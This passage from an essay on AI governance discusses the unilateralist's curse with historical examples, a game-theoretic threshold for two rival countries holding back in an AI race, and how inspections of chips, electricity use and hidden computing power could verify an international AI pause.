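Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence, demand a higher standard before acting alone, or defer to the group. American microbiologists set a good precedent in 1974, when they agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its dangers. They kept to this until a conference the following February, where they agreed on safety guidelines.

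The curse can also work against caution. If a treaty needs every country's signature, the country with the lowest opinion of it can block it. If any one of several governments could halt AI everywhere, the most alarmed government would decide for the rest.

The main objection is that much of the good in history has come from people who ignored the majority. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* argues more broadly for acting alone. This is a fair objection to requiring a vote before every bold act, but it is weaker when the act could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

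### What verification would have to show

A country that would hold back only if its rival does needs some way to check. In the two-country game, holding back is the better choice when its confidence that the rival is also holding back exceeds

24 / c

The countries need at least 80% confidence when c is 30, 60% when it is 40, and 24% when it is 100, so they need less trust in each other as the race becomes more dangerous.

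Imperfect inspections could provide this confidence. Suppose a government is initially 40% confident that its rival is complying, and inspectors never make false accusations. A clean report would then be enough if inspectors would catch cheating at least 56% of the time when c is 40, or at least 83% of the time when c is 30.

If c is below 24, even certainty isn't enough, because a cheater still gains. When c is 10, the gain is 14, so an agreement would also need penalties. If inspectors caught half of all cheats, the penalty would have to exceed 28, and the inspectors would have to catch the cheats before the forbidden system was finished.

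Inspectors would need to check where AI chips are, how people use them, and what the resulting systems can do, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of research on verification. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, countries can do some of this checking without permission, by looking for data centers from above, watching electricity use and rewarding whistleblowers. Other methods require access for inspectors or agreements about the chips themselves.

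The hard part of verifying an AI agreement is proving that each side is following the rules while protecting both sides' most important secrets. An ideal scheme would do both, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). A Lawfare article based on that report concludes that verification is possible but "not trivial".

Chips are much easier to find than research. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons program for years after joining the treaty that banned them, and a few people improving algorithms would be even easier to hide. Inspectors can partly make up for hidden research by keeping hidden computing power very small. If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, a three-year pause would require inspectors to show that no rival is hiding more than about 4% of what the most advanced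 system used. For a five-year pause, the limit would be about 0.6%. If algorithms improved twice as fast, the limit for a three-year pause would fall to 0.2%.
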